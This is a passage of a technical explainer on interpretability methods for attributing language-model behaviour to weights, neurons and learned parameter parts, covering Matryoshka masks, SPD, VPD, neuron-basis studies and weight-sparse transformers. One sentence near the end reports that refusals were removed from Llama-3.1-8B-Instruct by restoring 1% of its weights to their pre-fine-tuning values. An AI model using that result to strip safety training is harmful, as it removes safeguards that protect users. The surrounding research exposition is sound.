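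Expected gradients was best at picking out the real connections. Both it and Matryoshka identified almost perfectly the connections that mattered when removed one at a time. Matryoshka did better when the researchers zeroed many connections together. It also ranked the interference by how helpful it was, and at some sizes the reduced network had a lower loss than the complete one. In this test, gradients along a path found the important weights, and learning improved the choice of which weights to remove as a set. The test did not include the plain first-order score.

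In the other example, Matryoshka ranked image patches instead of weights. It learned which of the 196 patches in a photograph of a dog and a cat favoured the dog in a vision transformer's output. Keeping the top 2% of patches and blurring the others to their average colour was enough to make the correct breed the model's top prediction. The researchers trained and tested the ranking on that one picture, so the example shows only that the algorithm runs on vision models.

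### Is the extra accuracy worth the cost?

For heads and blocks, Matryoshka takes little computation. It used 500 backward passes per task, while first-order scores used 100 to 1,000, one per prompt, and integrated gradients with ten steps used ten times as many as first-order scores. DBM and Node Pruning needed 3,000 passes for a single size, and covering a range of sizes took about 50 times as much computation as Matryoshka. Replacing each component separately took 63,000 to 144,000 forward passes. For edges and neurons, Matryoshka needed 5,000 backward passes. Training ten times longer raised its CPR for heads and blocks from 2.06 to 2.30.

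A gradient is still much quicker for a single prompt because it needs only one pass. It also gives the same answer every time. Matryoshka's average CPR hardly varied across three training runs, but on the hardest science questions CPR had a standard deviation of 0.43, with a mean of 2.50.

Memory is the larger obstacle to scoring single weights. Adam stores two running averages alongside each score, so scoring every weight in gpt-oss-120b would take about 350 billion extra numbers. Plain gradient descent stores only the scores. It matched Adam for heads and blocks, but its CPR for neurons was less than half of Adam's when both versions favoured small budgets.

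A compromise would be to compute a first-order score for every weight, then learn a mask over only the few million highest-scoring weights. Edge pruning that starts from gradient scores has succeeded, which suggests that this could work. But the shortlist would exclude any weight with a gradient of zero, so the mask could not recover important weights whose gradients are zero because of saturation. Averaging the gradient along a path before making the shortlist would add some of these weights to it.

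## Is a single weight the right unit of attribution?

Even accurate scores for every weight could explain little about a model, because a function may be spread across many weights that each have other functions too. Parameter decomposition is an attempt to separate these functions by splitting weight matrices into learned parts, and it has partly worked in a small language model. For large models, more evidence supports using neurons as the unit of attribution, at least in the feed-forward layers.

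### Two concepts in the same weights

A layer with two inputs and two outputs might have a weight matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2). If concept A reaches the layer as the input (1, 1) and concept B as (1, −1), the layer doubles both.

For A, let J be the sum of the two outputs, and for B, the first output minus the second. J is 4 in each case. Both nonzero weights have a first-order score of 2, which is exactly how much J falls when either one is set to zero. But the scores are the same for A and B, so we can't use them to erase one concept and keep the other.

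Dividing the matrix differently, into one matrix with the rows (1, 1) and (1, 1) and another with the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), solves the problem. Subtracting the matrix of ones reduces the output for A to zero and leaves the output for B unchanged. This edit changes all four weights and turns both zeros into −1, so it cannot be made by setting weights to zero.

First-order scores extend to such parts. Removing a part P subtracts Pᵢⱼ from each weight Wᵢⱼ, so the predicted fall in J is

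score of P = Σ Pᵢⱼ · ∂J/∂Wᵢⱼ

The matrix of ones correctly scores 4 for A and 0 for B. The gradient contains the necessary information in this example, but knowing how to divide the matrix is hard.

### From gradient scores to learned importance

*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), which learns parts that add up to the network's weights. Meaningless parts can also do this, so APD aims for the network to need only a few parts for any one input. It uses gradient scores to choose the most important parts for each input, then trains the parts so that the chosen few reproduce the network's output.

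Ideally, the output also stays the same while the unneeded parts shrink to zero, whatever path they take. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, replaced the gradient scores with a measure of importance based on this condition. Each part has a causal importance g between 0 and 1 on each input. Multiplying the part by any number from g to 1 should leave the output unchanged, so a part with an importance of 0 can be removed.

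In the earlier example of J = min(1, w) with w = 4, the first-order score is 0, but the causal importance is 0.25 because J stays at 1 until w falls below a quarter of its original value. Causal importance therefore shows that the weight matters, but it measures how much of the weight is needed to keep J unchanged, not how far J would fall without it. It also has no sign, so it does not distinguish positive from negative components.

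Memory use was one reason for moving from APD to SPD. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe SPD as more scalable. APD stores each part as a full set of weights, so each part takes as much memory as the whole model, while SPD uses rank-one matrices, each the product of two vectors. Because SPD changed both the shape of the parts and the way of choosing them, comparing it with APD is not a clean test of gradient scores. A clean test would keep the parts fixed and compare both kinds of score with measured ablations.

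### Training against the worst ablation

Bushnaq and colleagues, half of them at the interpretability company Goodfire, extended SPD to a complete language model. Their method, adversarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), keeps the original model fixed and trains the parts as follows:

1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one parts plus a leftover. Each part responds to one direction in its input and writes in one direction of its output. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns.
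2. Run the original model on some text. A second network reads its activations and predicts the causal importance of every part at every token.
3. Multiply each part by a number between its importance and 1. The leftover always has an importance of 0, so its multiplier can take any value from 0 to 1.
4. Run the model with these altered weights and measure the KL divergence from its original predictions. Do this once with random multipliers and once with multipliers that an adversary has chosen, by gradient ascent, to do as much damage as possible.
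5. Adjust the parts and the second network to reduce the total loss, then repeat.

The total loss has five terms:

loss = β₁ · damage from the adversary + β₂ · damage from random multipliers + β₃ · importance + β₄ · frequency + β₅ · size of the leftover

The β values set how much each term counts. The importance term sums gᵖ over all parts, where p is a positive constant, and averages the sum over tokens. This term favors explaining each prediction with few parts.

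The frequency term multiplies each gᵖ by log₂(1 + F), where F is the total of gᵖ for that part over the whole batch of text. This discourages one part from performing several unrelated functions. Suppose a part has an importance of 1 on 200 tokens, half of them for one function and half for another. Before averaging, its frequency penalty is 200 × log₂ 201, or about 1,530. Two separate parts, each with an importance of 1 on 100 tokens, would have a combined penalty of about 1,332. The importance term would be 200 in both cases.

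Ablation is therefore part of the training as well as a check afterwards. It differs from zeroing a weight because VPD can remove a part at one token and keep it at the next.

The adversary guards against parts that only memorise the data. A decomposition could have a separate part for each training example and treat all the others as unimportant on that example. Each part would produce the right output on its own example, but switching some of the others back on would make that output wrong. VPD also treats two parts that cancel each other as important, since removing only one would change the output.

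### What VPD found in a small language model

The model has four layers and about 67 million weights. VPD decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million of those weights, but not its embeddings. It found about 10,000 parts in active use. On average, 205 of them had an importance above zero at each token.

The table shows how well the parts predict text. The last column gives the point in training at which the original model reached the same loss.

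| What remains | Loss | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| All parts, with random multipliers | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only parts with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only parts with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Together, the parts account for nearly everything the matrices do. With only the few parts selected for each token, the predictions are only as good as the model's were about an eighth of the way through training, which is a bigger drop than it appears from the loss figures.

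The selection is also vulnerable to a stronger adversary. The KL divergence from the original predictions rose from 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for damaging multipliers to 25.3 after 160 steps, so removing some combinations of parts judged unimportant severely changes the output. Bushnaq and colleagues do not want complete robustness, because an adversary can add up random interference from many parts that play no real role. They have not settled how much robustness is enough.

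*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026), the online version of the paper, reports a stronger result from runs in which VPD could use half, twice or four times the original number of parts. The number in active use did not grow with the number available. By contrast, transcoders, networks trained to imitate feed-forward layers, split their features into narrower ones when made larger. VPD's parts are therefore less likely to be a product of the chosen size.

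### How a part contributes to a prediction

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 58.6%. One part of the last attention layer's output matrix contributes most to this prediction, and removing it changes the top prediction to "his". This part receives information from "princess", apparently including that the word refers to a woman. A separate path through the feed-forward layers responds to "lost" and favours a pronoun.

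Braun and colleagues searched for the smallest set of parts that would preserve the prediction. With all the other parts switched off, six were enough to raise the probability of "her" to 89.5%. But when an adversary could switch the others back on in any combination, the probability fell below 0.05%. A search that included the adversary kept 150 parts, which held the probability at 44.3%. The six parts promote "her" but do not suppress the other words that the rest of the model might promote. Braun and colleagues expect the same problem wherever researchers find circuits by masking without an adversary.

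Other parts span more than one attention head. In the second layer, a query part and a key part together direct attention to recent tokens, and both have substantial weights in several heads. Scoring each head separately would split this function into pieces.

VPD still uses gradients to trace how one part influences another. It multiplies the earlier part's activation by its importance and by the gradient of the later part's activation. Braun and colleagues warn that this underestimates influence through saturated attention, a weakness it shares with scores for single weights.

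Braun and colleagues also edited one part of the model by hand. This part was active on characters that begin an emoticon, such as a colon, and they changed its output direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face. The edit worked, with some side effects. For comparison, they trained small sets of additional weights, called LoRA adapters, to do the same thing. An adapter trained on 947 examples achieved a better balance between the intended change and side effects than the hand edit. One trained on ten examples did better on text around the emoticon but worse on text in general. They say they picked this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so other edits may be harder.

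### The case for neurons

Learned parts would be less necessary if a model's own neurons were easy to interpret. Many researchers had given up on interpreting neurons because each one seemed to respond to unrelated things, but several studies in 2026 challenged that view.

Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* considers the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these sides had one main job and another 7% had two related jobs. Between 2% and 4% remained unexplained. Some responses that seemed unrelated had developed from one another during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata cautions that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are included and on what counts as one job.

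Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the residual stream as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two contexts that otherwise seem unrelated, a password-cracking program and a Gospel author. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

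This result concerns one input at a time. A neuron could still add different concepts on different inputs, and deleting it would affect all of those concepts. Shone and Dunlap also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons. These neurons mostly represent related concepts, so a fact can be readable even when there is no single place to edit it.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested how many neurons matter at once in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Zeroing the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each forward pass raised the loss by only 2.9%. Given written descriptions of the neurons, another model could distinguish passages in which a neuron was active from random text with 95% accuracy. Most neurons had one dominant role, but some had several.

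*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons are needed per token in 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss in each. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Individual neurons may therefore get easier to understand as models grow, while whole predictions get harder.

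A small number of neurons can be enough to control a narrow behaviour. For example, about 100 feed-forward neurons are enough to control whether a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, and gradient-based attribution can find them. Adding up the first-order scores of a neuron's outgoing weights gives the estimated effect of removing the neuron's output, so scoring neurons needs no separate attribution run.

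Attention layers still need other units, because they have no neurons of this kind. VPD's ability to find functions spread across heads is most useful there.

### Training models to have readable weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, researchers at OpenAI trained transformers with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron had only a few connections. This encourages the model to give each concept its own neuron or channel, because a concept spread over many channels needs a separate weight for each channel.

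On simple programming tasks, the parts of these models needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar training loss. One model had to close quoted text with the right kind of quotation mark. One of its neurons detected quotation marks and another distinguished single from double ones. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the text. Each connection in this chain has a clear purpose, so a score for a single weight would be easy to interpret.

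The drawback is that, for a given size, making the weights sparser makes the model worse at predicting text. Larger models improve the trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The results show that single weights can be good units of attribution in a model built for the purpose, but they are little evidence about the weights of an ordinary model.

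### Comparing the units

One backward pass gives first-order scores for single weights, rows and neurons. It can also score learned parts, using the formula for P, but only after someone has trained the decomposition.

It is harder to compare how well the effects add up. Shah and colleagues found that the effects of weight vectors in GPT-2 add up well. VPD trains its parts to be removable in any combination only when they are unimportant, so the effects of important parts may not add up.

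In one of Braun and colleagues' examples, the model gives ">" a probability of 54.7% after "< u , v". Removing one feed-forward part lowers this to 15.8%, removing another lowers it to 24.3%, and removing both lowers it to 4.6%. The separate removals divide the odds of ">" by 6.4 and 3.8, so removing both would divide them by about 24 if the effects were independent. Removing both actually divides the odds by 25, so the effects on the log-odds are almost exactly additive, though this is only one pair of parts on one prompt.

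| Unit | Cost of scoring | Additivity | Interpretation | Precision of editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single weight | One backward pass per prompt | No direct test in language models | Hard, except in weight-sparse models | Very small changes, but one weight may serve several functions |
| Matrix row | The same pass, or a few ablations per row for regression | Good in GPT-2, weaker for blocks of rows in Phi-2 | Depends on what the row's output represents | Changes everything that passes through the row |
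| Neuron | The same pass | Strong interactions in some tests | Often good, but limited to feed-forward layers | Changes all of the neuron's roles |
| Learned part | Requires training a decomposition first | Close to additive in one example | Often good in one small model, including attention | Can separate functions that share weights |

The best unit for explaining a behaviour may not be the best one for changing it. Arora and colleagues removed refusals from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by restoring 1% of its weights to their pre-fine-tuning values, without needing to interpret any of them. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) steered models with the vectors that selected neurons write to the residual stream, and did about as well as trained methods. Steering leaves the weights unchanged, so it would not remove knowledge permanently.
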